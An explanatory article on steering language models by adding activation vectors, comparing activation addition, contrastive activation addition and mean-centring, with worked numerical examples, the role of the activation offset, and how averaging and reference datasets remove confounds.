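# Steering a language model by adding activations: activation addition and mean-centring

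## What a steering vector changes inside a language model

A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a language model's internal state while the model runs, to change its output text. The model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, stay the same. Activation addition (ActAdd) and mean-centring are two ways of making a steering vector without any training. ActAdd starts from a pair of short prompts, and mean-centring starts from a collection of example texts.

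In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, the opening "I hate you because". Without steering, the model continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With a vector from the prompts "Love" and "Hate" added to its internal state, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". They printed the most compelling of three completions for each such demonstration, so the example shows what the method can do but not how often it works. The vector changed the model's activations, which are numbers that exist only while it processes a text, and left the opening and the weights the same.

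### From a prompt to the next token

GPT-2 and most well-known language models since are decoder-only transformers. Such a model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The prompt "I love dogs" becomes three tokens, preceded by a marker for the start of the text.

The model first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. This vector has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in GPT-2-XL. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector to which every layer adds its output. In steering, an activation is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer.

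Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from one position in the text to another, always from earlier to later. The feed-forward part (often called the MLP) then works on each position separately. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) writes the two steps compactly, with x_i for the activation at position i:

x̃_i = x_i + Attn(x_1, …, x_i)

x_i at the next layer = x̃_i + MLP(x̃_i)

The plus signs mean that each layer adds to the activation rather than replacing it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that the activation after any layer therefore equals the initial embedding plus everything the layers have added up to that point. The description of the residual stream as a shared channel, which every component takes its input from and adds its output to, comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

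After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by the unembedding matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024), and the program running the model draws the next token from them. One run from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass. To write a paragraph, the program appends each new token to the text and runs the model again.

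The next token depends only on the scores at the last position. Because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, the last position is the only one with access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. A change to an activation at the last position affects the next token directly, but a change earlier in the prompt can affect it only if attention in a later layer carries the change forward.

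### The addition

Steering interrupts the forward pass at a chosen layer and does one sum:

h' = h + c·v

Steering replaces the activation h at some position with h' = h + cv, where v is the steering vector and c is a number that sets its strength. The forward pass then continues from h' as usual. When c is zero, the model behaves as before, and when c is negative, the vector pushes the activation in the opposite direction. The model's weights don't change, so an engineer can switch the effect off by no longer adding the vector.

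Turner and colleagues illustrate this with made-up numbers for a model whose residual stream is one number wide. Just before layer 6, the four positions of "I love dogs" (counting the start marker) hold the values −10, 20, 35 and 5. A second forward pass, on the single word "wedding", gives −10 and 36 at the same layer. Adding these to the first two positions at strength 1, with nothing subtracted, gives −20, 56, 35 and 5. The model predicts the next word from the position of "dogs", which is still 5 after the addition. But that position ends the pass at 15 instead of 12, because attention from layer 6 onwards draws on the positions that did change, as it does with a real steering vector.

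In a real model, the added vector acts in two ways. It stays in the running sum up to the unembedding, where it directly shifts the scores. It also changes the input to every later attention and feed-forward step, which changes what those steps add to the sum. This second effect is hard to predict from the vector alone because the later layers are not linear. The equations above also leave out the rescaling that each part of a layer applies to the activation before using it. Because of this rescaling, the vector's effect depends on the size of c·v relative to h, so a value of c that has a slight effect in one place can overwhelm the activation in another.

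### Making the vector and placing it

Using the equation requires two choices that are easy to confuse. The first is how to make v. The second is where to add it (the layer and token positions) and how strongly (the value of c).

As far as the making goes, ActAdd and mean-centring are close relatives. Both have the form

v = mean(A) − mean(B)

where A and B are two sets of activations at the same layer. In ActAdd, A comes from a single prompt and B from another, so each mean is the mean of one thing. The subtraction also goes position by position, which makes an ActAdd "vector" strictly a short row of vectors, one for each token of the prompts. In mean-centring, A comes from a target dataset, a set of texts that show the wanted behaviour, and B from a sample of ordinary text. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, average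 over all the token positions in the target texts, and the result is one vector. In both cases whatever A and B have in common drops out. Whatever else distinguishes them, wanted or not, stays in.

Where a steering vector is added is a separate choice from how it is computed, and the two papers choose differently. Turner and colleagues align their vector with the start of the user's prompt, while Jorgensen and colleagues add theirs at the final token. Neither method requires its particular placement. Jorgensen and colleagues' algorithm takes the steering method as an input, so the user decides how to apply the vector v that it computes. An engineer could add a mean-centred vector at every position, or average an ActAdd difference over its tokens and add it at the last one. If one published method beats another, the reason may therefore be a better vector or merely better placement.

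Mean-centring does its subtraction once, before generation, and only to compute v. The name has misled people into thinking that the method also shifts the model's activations to average zero as it generates text. When the model processes the user's prompt, h still has its usual offset (the large component that nearly all activations at a layer share), and the operation is still h' = h + c·v. Centring the activations during generation would mean passing h − mean(B) to the next layer, which is a different intervention and probably a damaging one, since the later layers were trained with the offset in place.

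Mean-centring leaves the offset in the model's activations, even at strength 1, where the sum is h + mean(A) − mean(B). Subtracting the ordinary mean, mean(B), removes the offset from h, but the target mean, mean(A), contains the offset too, so adding it puts the offset back. The method's name reflects the 2018 work that inspired it, in which Mu and Viswanath improved word vectors by centring the vectors themselves, subtracting their mean from each one.

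### Why adding a direction could work

It is not obvious that a model should still produce readable text after a steering vector is added. As Turner and colleagues remark, most programs would produce nonsense if you added values to roughly chosen memory locations partway through a run, and nobody trained GPT-2 to handle such changes.

The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, for which both papers cite *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues. It holds that a network represents many concepts as directions in the space of its activations. Suppose that this is true, and write an activation as

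h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + everything else

where f₁ is the direction for, say, affection, and a₁ measures how much of it is present. Adding c·f₁ turns a₁ into a₁ + c and leaves the other terms alone. If a later part of the model detects affection by taking a weighted sum of the activation, w·h, its reading goes up by c(w·f₁). That amount does not depend on h. So the hypothesis predicts that one vector, computed once, should push in the same direction on prompts that have nothing to do with the texts it came from. It also suggests how to find the vector: subtract two activations that differ mainly in a₁, and f₁ is most of what remains.

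*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak version of the hypothesis that concepts are directions, in which some concepts are approximately directions, from a strong one, in which all or nearly all are. Steering towards one concept requires only that the weak version hold for that concept. Steering without side effects also requires the directions to be at right angles to each other, so that a push along one does not move the model along the rest. According to the same paper, the right angles are rarely exact in practice, directions can drift between layers and between languages, and magnitudes may saturate, although a partial fit is often good enough.

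*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses rather than a single claim, and that they differ in which representations they count as the same. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have found concepts that models represent non-linearly. There may be no single vector to add for those concepts.

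Much of the evidence in favour comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites work by Marks and Tegmark in which a probe distinguished true statements from false ones across a range of topics. A probe shows that a linear rule can recover information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Steering is a stronger test, as Turner and colleagues argue, because adding the direction changes what the model writes. They limit the claim to the contexts they examined, which seems right. A vector that works is good evidence that its direction matters on prompts like those tested, but it is only weak evidence for the strong version of the hypothesis.

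### Where the two methods came from

Researchers did arithmetic on meanings before the transformer existed. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues showed that subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". In 2016 White applied the same idea to image generators. He made a "smile vector" by averaging the internal vectors of pictures with smiles and subtracting the average for pictures without, which is mean(A) − mean(B). Women smiled more often than men in the photographs, so the smile vector also made faces less masculine unless he balanced the two groups by gender.

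Language models came next, at first with a method that needed more computation. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) left the weights of a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 unchanged and altered its internal state at every generated token. They used a small attribute model to guide the changes, either a list of words on a topic or a one-layer classifier with about a thousand parameters per attribute. At each step they calculated how to shift the stored results of earlier tokens (the keys and values that attention uses) to make the wanted attribute more likely, and repeated the shift, usually three to ten times, before drawing the next token. Following the attribute model alone soon led to unnatural text, so they also kept the output close to that of the unmodified model. The strength of the shift was adjustable, and setting it to zero restored the original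 model. The method produced no fixed vector to save and reuse, and it had to run a calculation backwards through the network for every token.

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, produced a fixed vector for each sentence. They froze the smallest GPT-2 and used gradient descent, a step-by-step numerical search, to find a vector that made the model write the sentence when they added it to the activations. Vectors added in the middle of the network, at layer 6 or 7 of 12, recovered the sentences almost perfectly, scoring 99 or more out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. Vectors added at the embedding scored about 34, and those added just before the unembedding scored under 7. The last result fits the two effects described above, since no layers remained to act on the vector and shifting the model's output scores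 directly achieved very little.

They then averaged the vectors found for 100 positive restaurant reviews and those found for 100 negative ones, subtracted one mean from the other, and added the difference, multiplied by a strength, to the vector of a new sentence. "The taste is excellent!" did not change at strengths 0.5 and 1. At 1.5 it became repetitive text about bitter taste, and at 2 it became "the taste is unpleasant." The difference again has the form mean(A) − mean(B), but each averaged vector had to be found by a search, and so did the vector for every new sentence.

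In a May 2023 post about GPT-2-XL, Turner and his collaborators took v directly from the activations of ordinary prompts instead of searching for it, using one forward pass for each prompt. The ActAdd paper followed in August 2023. Its later versions have a new title and include experiments on LLaMA-3, which Meta released in 2024, so some of the results are more recent than August 2023.

Jorgensen and colleagues published mean-centring in December 2023 and presented it partly as a way to address a limitation of ActAdd. ActAdd's prompt pairs work best when the wanted property has an opposite, as love has hate. The researchers wanted to steer stories towards fantasy or science fiction, where it is unclear what the second prompt should be.

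## Making the vector from contrasting prompts

To make an ActAdd vector, an engineer needs two short prompts and access to the model's activations. Turner and colleagues found most of their pairs within minutes, and several are obvious opposites, such as "Love" and "Hate". Contrastive activation addition (CAA) also subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's, but it does this for hundreds of pairs and averages the results. It takes more preparation, but its vector depends less on the wording of any one pair.

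### From two prompts to a row of vectors

ActAdd starts with a prompt p₊ that shows the wanted property and a counter-prompt p₋ that shows its opposite or nothing in particular. Single words are enough, but Turner and colleagues also used phrases, such as "Intent to praise" with "Intent to hurt", and whole sentences.

The two prompts then have to line up token by token. GPT-2's tokenizer usually includes the space before a word in its token, so "weddings" with a space in front is one token, while "Weddings" without one splits into "W", "edd" and "ings". Turner and colleagues therefore put a space in front of such words to keep each word at one position, though they did not always do this. "Anger" and "Calm", one of their working pairs, have no leading space and split into "Ang" + "er" and "Cal" + "m".

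If one prompt still has fewer tokens than the other, the engineer adds spaces to the end of the shorter one. "Love" is one token in GPT-2 and "Hate" is two, so "Love" needs a space after it. The engineer then runs the model on each prompt, records the activation at every position just before the chosen layer, and subtracts:

r_i = h₊,i − h₋,i

where i is the position. The result is a row of vectors, one for each position. To steer, the program multiplies each r_i by the strength c and adds it to the activation at position i of the user's prompt. For "I hate you because", the alignment looks like this:

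| Position | "Love" and a space | "Hate" | Vector in the row | User's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | start marker | zero | start marker |
| 1 | Love | H | "Love" minus "H" | I |
| 2 | space | ate | space minus "ate" | hate |
| 3 | | | none | you |
| 4 | | | none | because |

The row of vectors should be shorter than the user's prompt, because Turner and colleagues found that changing the activations at the prompt's last position reliably broke the syntax of the text that followed.

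The vector at the start marker is zero because attention brings information only from earlier positions to later ones. At position 0 the model has processed only the marker, which is the same in both prompts, so the two activations are identical at every layer. The same applies to any opening the two prompts share. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France" have the same tokens up to the last word, so every vector in their row is zero except the last. Turner and colleagues added this row, at layer 24 and strength 10, to "To see the eiffel tower, people flock to". Its only nonzero vector falls on the comma. GPT-2-XL continued with "the Vatican", whereas the unsteered model continued with the Place de la Concorde in Paris.

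The subtraction can also pair tokens that nobody meant to compare. In the table, the vector at position 1 is "Love" minus "H", and the activation for "H" contains no information about the "ate" that follows, so nothing specific to hatred appears until position 2. Longer prompts can be even less aligned. One of Turner and colleagues' pairs is "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly", where the subtraction pairs "talk" with "do" and "about" with "not". The vector still made GPT-2-XL talk about weddings in their printed example, so exact alignment is probably helpful but not essential.

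The made-up "I love dogs" example shows what the counter-prompt changes. With nothing subtracted, adding "wedding" changed the activations from −10, 20, 35 and 5 to −20, 56, 35 and 5. Suppose the counter-prompt is a single space, which gives −10 and 6 at the same layer. Subtracting these from the values for "wedding" gives −10 − (−10) = 0 and 36 − 6 = 30, so the steered activations are −10, 50, 35 and 5. The marker's activation is unchanged, and the activation at "I" rises by 30, the difference between "wedding" and a space. At strength 2 it would rise by 60, to 80.

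As before, "dogs" stays at 5 and is affected by the change only in the later layers, through attention. Each token the model generates can also attend to the changed positions, so an addition at the start of the prompt continues to influence the text. Most programs store the keys and values of earlier tokens, so they need to make the addition only once, when they process the prompt.

### Why there is a second prompt

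Turner and colleagues report that adding the activations of p₊ alone works less well than adding a difference. Their list of failures includes adding "Love" at layer 10 and strength 3, with a blank as the counter-prompt. GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you're a jerk. You are the worst person I've ever met". With "Love" minus "Hate", it continued the same opening with affectionate text.

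This evidence is limited because the successful vector was added at layer 6 with strength 5, so the layer and strength changed along with the counter-prompt. Each printed example is also a single completion. The comparison is consistent with a benefit from using an opposite, but it does not show how large the benefit is.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a benefit. Any counter-prompt, even a blank, removes most of the offset. An opposite removes more. Suppose that the activation for "Love" contains a component e for strong emotion and a component s for positive feeling, that the activation for "Hate" contains e and −s, and that a blank contains neither. Then, leaving out what all three share:

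"Love" − blank = e + s

"Love" − "Hate" = (e + s) − (e − s) = 2s

Subtracting the blank leaves strong emotion in the vector, and strong emotion fits a hostile continuation of "I hate you because" as well as a loving one. Subtracting "Hate" removes the strong emotion and doubles the push towards positive feeling when the vector is added at the same strength. Real activations are unlikely to divide up so neatly, but the example shows how the counter-prompt helps define the direction, which is the role Turner and colleagues give it. "Love" minus "Friendship" would therefore be a different vector from "Love" minus "Hate".

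Using an opposite as the contrasting prompt seems to carry over to newer models. The page *activation addition*, which reproduces a later version of the paper, describes the same procedure on Llama-3.1-8B, adding "Love" minus "Hate" at layer 6 with strength 3.

However, many properties, such as being about weddings, have no opposite. Turner and colleagues therefore subtracted the activations for a space from those for "weddings". They did the same with the prompt "Bush did 9/11 because", and GPT-2-XL then completed "Barack Obama was born in" with "a secret CIA prison". A neutral counter-prompt can work, at least for a topic or a conspiratorial style.

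Turner and colleagues recommend repeated spaces as a neutral counter-prompt and found that the end-of-text token works notably poorly. They give no figures or explanation for either claim. One possible explanation for the poor result is that GPT-2 uses the end-of-text token as its start marker, so the token's activations may be unlike those of ordinary text. Subtracting them would then add a large, irrelevant component to the vector.

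### Is the vector only a disguised word?

Because layers only add to the residual stream, the activation for "Anger" at layer 20 may still contain much of the word's original embedding. If that embedding causes most of the steering effect, ActAdd is a roundabout way of adding an extra word to the prompt. Turner and colleagues find this plausible for the simpler interventions. They also point out that no prompt can hold three times "wedding" minus three times a space at a single position. This shows that steering vectors can change the model's activations in ways that words cannot, but not whether the useful vectors do so.

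They therefore tested the idea on the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, which they normally add at layer 20 with strength 10. They still added the vector at layer 20 but changed the layer the activations came from, and had GPT-2-XL complete "I think you're".

| Source of the vector added at layer 20 | Effect on the text |
|---|---|
| Activations from layer 20, as usual | Abusive |
| Raw embeddings of the words | At most very slightly angrier than normal |
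| Activations from layer 2 | Noticeably angrier, but swinging between insults and "you're a very nice person" |

With raw embeddings, the printed completion begins "a little bit of a liar", which shows little anger. Turner and colleagues conclude that most of the effect comes from what layers 0 to 19 compute from the words, and that layers 0 and 1 already contribute much of it.

This conclusion is less certain because the vectors also differed in size. Activations are much smaller early in the model and grow sharply between layers 0 and 2, so adding the raw embeddings changed the activations less. The paper does not report a trial with the embeddings scaled up to the size of the layer-20 vector, which would separate the two explanations. The researchers also judged anger by reading the completions, without a score.

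The anger vector seems to capture more than the word in its prompt, but a topic vector may well partly encode the word itself. The wedding vector works even when added at the first layer, where it contains little more than embeddings. Turner and colleagues also suggest raising the frequency penalty, which makes the model less likely to repeat tokens, when words from the steering prompts appear too often in the output.

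### Many pairs instead of one

A vector made from a single pair of prompts also captures any accidental effects of their wording. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) criticised ActAdd for working inconsistently across behaviours and being sensitive to the prompt, and used hundreds of pairs instead. The paper appeared at the ACL conference in August 2024 under the first author's other surname, and much of the later work cites it as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024).

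Each CAA pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answers. For example, one question about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or change, asks whether the model consents to using more slang, as its developers would like. Answer A is to consent and answer B is to decline, so the positive prompt is the question followed by "A" and the negative prompt is the same question followed by "B". The two prompts are identical before the letter, so their activations are the same at every earlier position. Panickssery and colleagues record the activations at the letter.

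The activations at the answer letter can carry information about a behaviour such as corrigibility because the model has to predict the text after the letter, and it helps to represent which answer the letter stands for. Panickssery and colleagues checked this by giving Llama 2 7B Chat an answer and letting it continue. It typically justified the answer, and after a sycophantic one it gave reasons for agreeing with the user even where it would normally disagree. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applies CAA to the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. It too takes activations from the last token, on the grounds that attention has given that token information from all the preceding text.

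The CAA vector at a given layer is the average of the differences:

v = (1/n) Σ [a(q_k, y_k⁺) − a(q_k, y_k⁻)]

Here a is the activation at the answer letter, q_k is the k-th question, y_k⁺ is the letter that matches the behaviour, and y_k⁻ is the other letter. The number of pairs n ranged from 290 for corrigibility to 1,000 for hallucination and sycophancy. Most questions came from evaluation sets published by Anthropic, and GPT-4 wrote the ones on hallucination and refusal. Because the method needs only forward passes, making a vector took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

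Panickssery and colleagues then rescaled the vectors for all seven behaviours they studied to the same length. Without this step, a strength of 1 would change the activations more for some behaviours than for others. They did not equalise lengths across layers, because activations naturally grow from one layer to the next.

During generation, CAA adds c·v at every position after the user's prompt. This changes the activations for each token of the reply directly, whereas ActAdd changes only a few positions at the start and relies on attention to carry the effect forward. CAA can do this because it produces a single vector, which can be added at any position. *Scaling laws for activation steering* adds the vector at every position, including those of the prompt.

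A vector averaged over more pairs is still the same for every text the model processes. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation of CAA. Because CAA adds the same c·v whether the model was about to refuse or comply, the strength alone does not determine how the steered model behaves. ActAdd has the same limitation, since its row is also fixed before the user's prompt arrives.

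### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Write the difference from pair k as

d_k = s + b + e_k

where s is the direction of the behaviour, b is anything else that separates the positive prompts from the negative ones on average, and e_k is peculiar to pair k and averages to zero over many pairs. The mean of n differences is

v = s + b + (e₁ + … + e_n)/n

If the e_k are independent and each has typical size σ, the last term has typical size σ/√n, so halving this noise takes four times as many pairs. ActAdd uses one pair, which leaves the noise at σ. With 290 pairs it falls to about σ/17, and with 1,000 pairs to about σ/32.

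The gain can be large when single pairs are noisy. Suppose that b is zero, σ is three times the length of s, and the noise is at right angles to s, which is nearly true of random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Between v and s, it is about 0.32 with one pair and 0.98 with 290.

Real pairs are not independent, though. For example, questions that GPT-4 wrote from one set of instructions are likely to share phrasing and subject matter. If the noise in any two pairs has correlation ρ, the last term has a typical size of σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which never falls below σ√ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand pairs leave slightly more noise than ten independent ones. Past a certain point, varying the questions helps more than writing more of the same kind.

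Averaging over more pairs does not remove b. The answer letters are an example, because "A" and "B" have different activations whatever the question. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate their activations by letter. Let g be the part of the difference that comes from "A" being a different token from "B", and let p be the fraction of pairs in which "A" is the answer that matches the behaviour. Pairs whose matching answer is "A" contribute +g and the others contribute −g, so the average contains (2p − 1)g. This is zero if the matching answer is "A" in exactly half the pairs, 0.2g if it is "A" in 60% of them, and g if it is always "A".

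A vector with a large share of g would push the model towards writing "A". On a test with the same imbalance between letters, some of that push would look like success at steering the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues do not say whether the two letters matched the behaviour equally often in the pairs they used to make the vectors. Anyone who builds such a dataset should balance the letters in this way.

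Other confounds are harder to balance because they usually accompany the behaviour. If a dataset's refusals are more formal than its compliant answers, the refusal vector will contain some formality, however many questions the dataset has. White's smile vector had this problem with gender, which he solved by balancing the two groups of photographs.

Panickssery and colleagues checked whether a dataset captured more than the letters. They projected the activations onto two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and looked for separate clusters for the behaviour and its opposite. These clusters appeared about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, they were absent at layer 9 and visible at layer 10. The clusters are a good sign that s is present in the vector, but they do not rule out a confound that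 always accompanies the behaviour, since such a confound would produce the same clusters.

The average of the differences between paired activations equals the average of the positive activations minus the average of the negative ones, so shuffling the negative prompts among the pairs would give the same v. Pairing is still useful because it guarantees that both sets contain the same questions, whose average effect then cancels. With two unpaired collections of text, any average difference in subject, length or style would stay in the vector.

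## Making the vector from a dataset by mean-centring

Mean-centring starts from two such unpaired collections. To steer towards fantasy, an engineer needs only some fantasy stories and a sample of ordinary text.

The simpler method of adding the average activation of the fantasy stories works badly, because that average consists mostly of the offset.

### The offset

At most layers, activations are centred far from zero, so they all point in roughly the same direction. Researchers call this anisotropy. They usually measure it by the average cosine similarity between the activations of unrelated tokens, which would be close to 0 if the activations pointed evenly in all directions.

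Jorgensen and colleagues plot this average layer by layer for GPT-2, GPT-J (6 billion parameters), GPT-NeoX (20 billion) and Llama-2. It is lowest in Llama-2, so forgetting to subtract the offset should do less harm there. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) report the same effect in UniAR, a newer model that generates both text and images. At its middle layers, two random text activations, or two random image activations, have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

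That number translates into a rough size for the offset. Write each activation as b + u, where b is the offset and u is the part that varies from token to token. If the u's are unrelated to each other and to b, and have similar lengths, the average cosine similarity is about

|b|² / (|b|² + |u|²)

At 0.75, the offset makes up three quarters of an activation's squared length, or about 87% of its length. All the differences between tokens' activations are in the remaining quarter of the squared length.

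Why models develop an offset is less clear. *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023), a post by the mean-centring paper's first author, measures the average similarity in GPT-2-XL on ten sequences from a copy of GPT-2's training data. The similarity starts small and rises a lot after the first layer, so the large mean cannot come from the embeddings alone.

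ojorgensen guesses that the offset helps preserve information about how strongly a feature is present. Each part of a layer rescales the activation to a standard length before using it. Without an offset, activations of 0.5f and 5f would become identical after rescaling, and the difference between a slightly loving text and a very loving one would be lost. With an offset of 10 at right angles to f, the rescaled amounts of f are about 0.05 and 0.45, which later layers can easily distinguish. ojorgensen did not test this explanation, and mean-centring does not depend on it.

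### From the offset to an algorithm

Jorgensen and colleagues treat an activation as the sum of three parts. With h for the activation and u for whatever the other two parts leave over, it is

h = αf + b + u

where f is the direction of the wanted feature, α is how strongly the text expresses it, and b is the offset. Averaging over the target dataset gives

mean(A) = ᾱf + b + ū

with bars for averages. If the target texts vary enough in everything but the wanted feature, the u's largely cancel and ū is close to zero. What remains is the feature plus the offset. The mean activation of ordinary text is roughly b alone, so subtracting it leaves the feature:

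v = mean(A) − mean(B) ≈ ᾱf

The derivation holds only if f is a fixed direction, which is the linear representation hypothesis applied to one feature. The offset must also be the same in both sets of texts, which can fail when the sets are very different kinds of input. In UniAR, the similarity between a random text activation and a random image activation is about 0.65 instead of 0.75. Zeng and colleagues found that the average activation for happy images is more than ten times closer to the average for sad images than to the average for happy sentences. Subtracting a mean over text from a mean over happy images would therefore give a vector that mostly encodes "image". A milder version of this problem could arise if the target texts are chat transcripts, with markers for each speaker's turn, and the reference texts are plain web pages.

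Mean-centring also assumes that ordinary text contains little of the wanted feature, but violating this assumption does little harm. If ordinary text expresses the feature with average strength ᾱ_B, the vector becomes (ᾱ − ᾱ_B)f, which is shorter but points the same way.

The assumption that ū is close to zero is the most likely to fail. It fails whenever the target texts share something besides the wanted feature.

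As a procedure, the method is short:

1. Choose a layer, a target dataset and a reference dataset.
2. Run the model on every target text, record the activations at that layer, and average them over all token positions.
3. Do the same for the reference texts.
4. Subtract the reference mean from the target mean, and give the result to whichever steering method will add it.

An engineer can compute the reference mean once for each layer and reuse it for every later target. The target dataset can be small. For the fantasy vector in the August 2023 post, ojorgensen had ChatGPT write 200 stories of about eight lines each, with a sampling temperature of 1 so that they would differ. A vector for Shakespearean style used another 200 texts. Averaging 200 independent stories shrinks their incidental features to about a fourteenth of their size in a single story, by the same square-root rule as for CAA's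 pairs. Tokens from the same story share its subject, so a few long stories would average out these features less well than many short ones.

Ideally, the reference texts would be a sample of the model's own training data, but many developers do not publish theirs. Similar data seems to be good enough. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (Postmus and Abreu, 2024) used a subset of GPT-2's training data to centre vectors for GPT-J, which EleutherAI trained on a different dataset, and accuracy still rose on all five tasks with reported figures.

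### Looking at the vectors as words

One quick check on a steering vector is to multiply it by the unembedding matrix, as if it were a final activation. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the vector directly promotes most.

ojorgensen did this for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories at layer 29 of GPT-2-XL's 48. Without centring, the three vectors had the same top seven tokens in the same order: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense", "fateful", "vast" and "larger". They differed only in the eighth. Most other intermediate layers gave a similar result.

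After subtracting the mean of ordinary text, the fantasy vector's top tokens included "Elven", "enchantment", "realms" and "magical", and the science fiction vector's included "cosmic", "interstellar" and "wasteland". The stories and the model were the same, so the subtraction caused the change. Before the subtraction, the offset added the same large scores to all three lists, which hid the much smaller contributions of the genres.

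The check does not measure the vector's effect through the later layers. Still, seven shared tokens out of eight strongly suggests that the three averages are mostly the same vector.

Adding an uncentred average is unspecific and could also do harm by weakening the prompt. Suppose the activation for the user's prompt is b + u and the vector is b + s, where b is the offset, u is the prompt's own content and s is the genre. Adding the vector at strength 1 gives 2b + u + s, which halves the size of u relative to b. At strength 3, u is a quarter of its original relative size. Because the next layer rescales the sum, later layers work with a fainter version of the prompt. A centred vector leaves b and u in their original proportion.

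### What the reference dataset removes

Suppose a model's activations have only four axes, which measure the offset, love, hate and verse, in that order. An engineer wants more love in the output and collects love poems as the target dataset. The poems' average activation is (10, 2, 0, 1.5). The quality of a steering vector is its cosine similarity with the love axis.

| Average subtracted | Resulting vector | Cosine with love |
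|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (10, 2, 0, 1.5) | 0.19 |
| Ordinary text, (10, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 1.5) | 0.80 |
| Other verse, (10, 0, 0, 1.5) | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 1.00 |

Subtracting the mean activation of ordinary text removes the offset and brings the biggest improvement. But the vector would still push the model towards writing in verse, because the love poems are in verse and most ordinary text is not. Subtracting the mean activation of poems on other subjects removes both the offset and the push towards verse.

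When ojorgensen subtracted the mean activation for ordinary text from the mean for sports stories, the top tokens included "swirling", "clenched", "pounding" and "longing", which could come from any dramatic story. With the mean for stories from various genres subtracted instead, the top tokens were "applause", "clinch", "cheering", "spectators" and "scoreboard", with "Wembley" a little further down. Stories written by ChatGPT probably also share a style that most web pages lack, and subtracting the mean for other ChatGPT stories would remove that style too.

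A reference set can match the target set too closely. Suppose the other verse is also quite loving, with an average of (10, 1.5, 0, 1.5). The vector is then (0, 0.5, 0, 0), which still points in the love direction but is only a quarter as long. If chance variation in the two datasets adds an error of length 0.3 at right angles to that direction, the vector's cosine with the love direction is 0.86, compared with 0.99 for the longer vector. The ideal reference texts share everything with the target texts except the wanted property, and have as little of that property as possible.

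ActAdd's counter-prompt can be seen as a reference dataset with one member. Suppose the prompt "Love" has the activation (10, 2, 0, 0) and "Hate" has (10, 0, 2, 0). Subtracting the second from the first removes the shared offset and gives (0, 2, −2, 0). This vector has a cosine of 0.71 with the love direction, because it contains "less hate" in the same amount as "more love".

Turner and his collaborators had reported that ActAdd preserved the model's abilities better when it used a pair of prompts, but they had no settled explanation. Subtracting the second prompt's activations cancels the offset and anything else the two prompts share, and it can also add the reverse of a feature that only the second prompt has. A post by ojorgensen attributes an important part of the benefit to removing the offset, though ojorgensen had not yet run a systematic experiment.

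Whether the "less hate" is a flaw depends on the purpose. It is probably welcome when steering "I hate you because" towards affection, and if the model represents love and hate as opposite ends of one axis, subtracting hate introduces no separate change. For a pair such as fantasy and sports, though, the second term does. In one of the post's examples, GPT-2 Small continues a sentence about a son who was out kicking a football. Without steering, the son goes to the gym next, but with fantasy minus sports added, he goes to a lake and meets a magical creature. Since the vector pushes towards fantasy and away from sports at once, we cannot tell from this example which push moved the story away from the gym.

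### A test with a planted topic

The four-axis example implies that a topic shared by the target texts but not by the reference texts will spoil the vector. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by planting such a topic.

The experiment used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark in which a steered model follows ordinary instructions while bringing in a concept such as fishing or dog training. Another language model rates each response from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

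Their version of mean-centring subtracts the grand mean, the average of all the concepts' mean activations. They grouped the instructions behind the examples into five topics and built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

| Vector | Data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grand mean subtracted | Natural mix | 0.565 |
| Grand mean subtracted | 90% one topic | 0.306 |
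| The same, with the topic direction deleted | 90% one topic | 0.583 |

The skewed data lowered the vector's score by 46%. The vector's cosine similarity with the direction of the planted topic was 0.849, so the topic made up about 72% of its squared length. Removing that direction raised the score to slightly above its level on the natural mix, though doing so requires knowing the topic of every example. This is strong evidence that the topic caused the loss, because removing it would not have restored the whole score if the skewed data had also captured the concepts less well.

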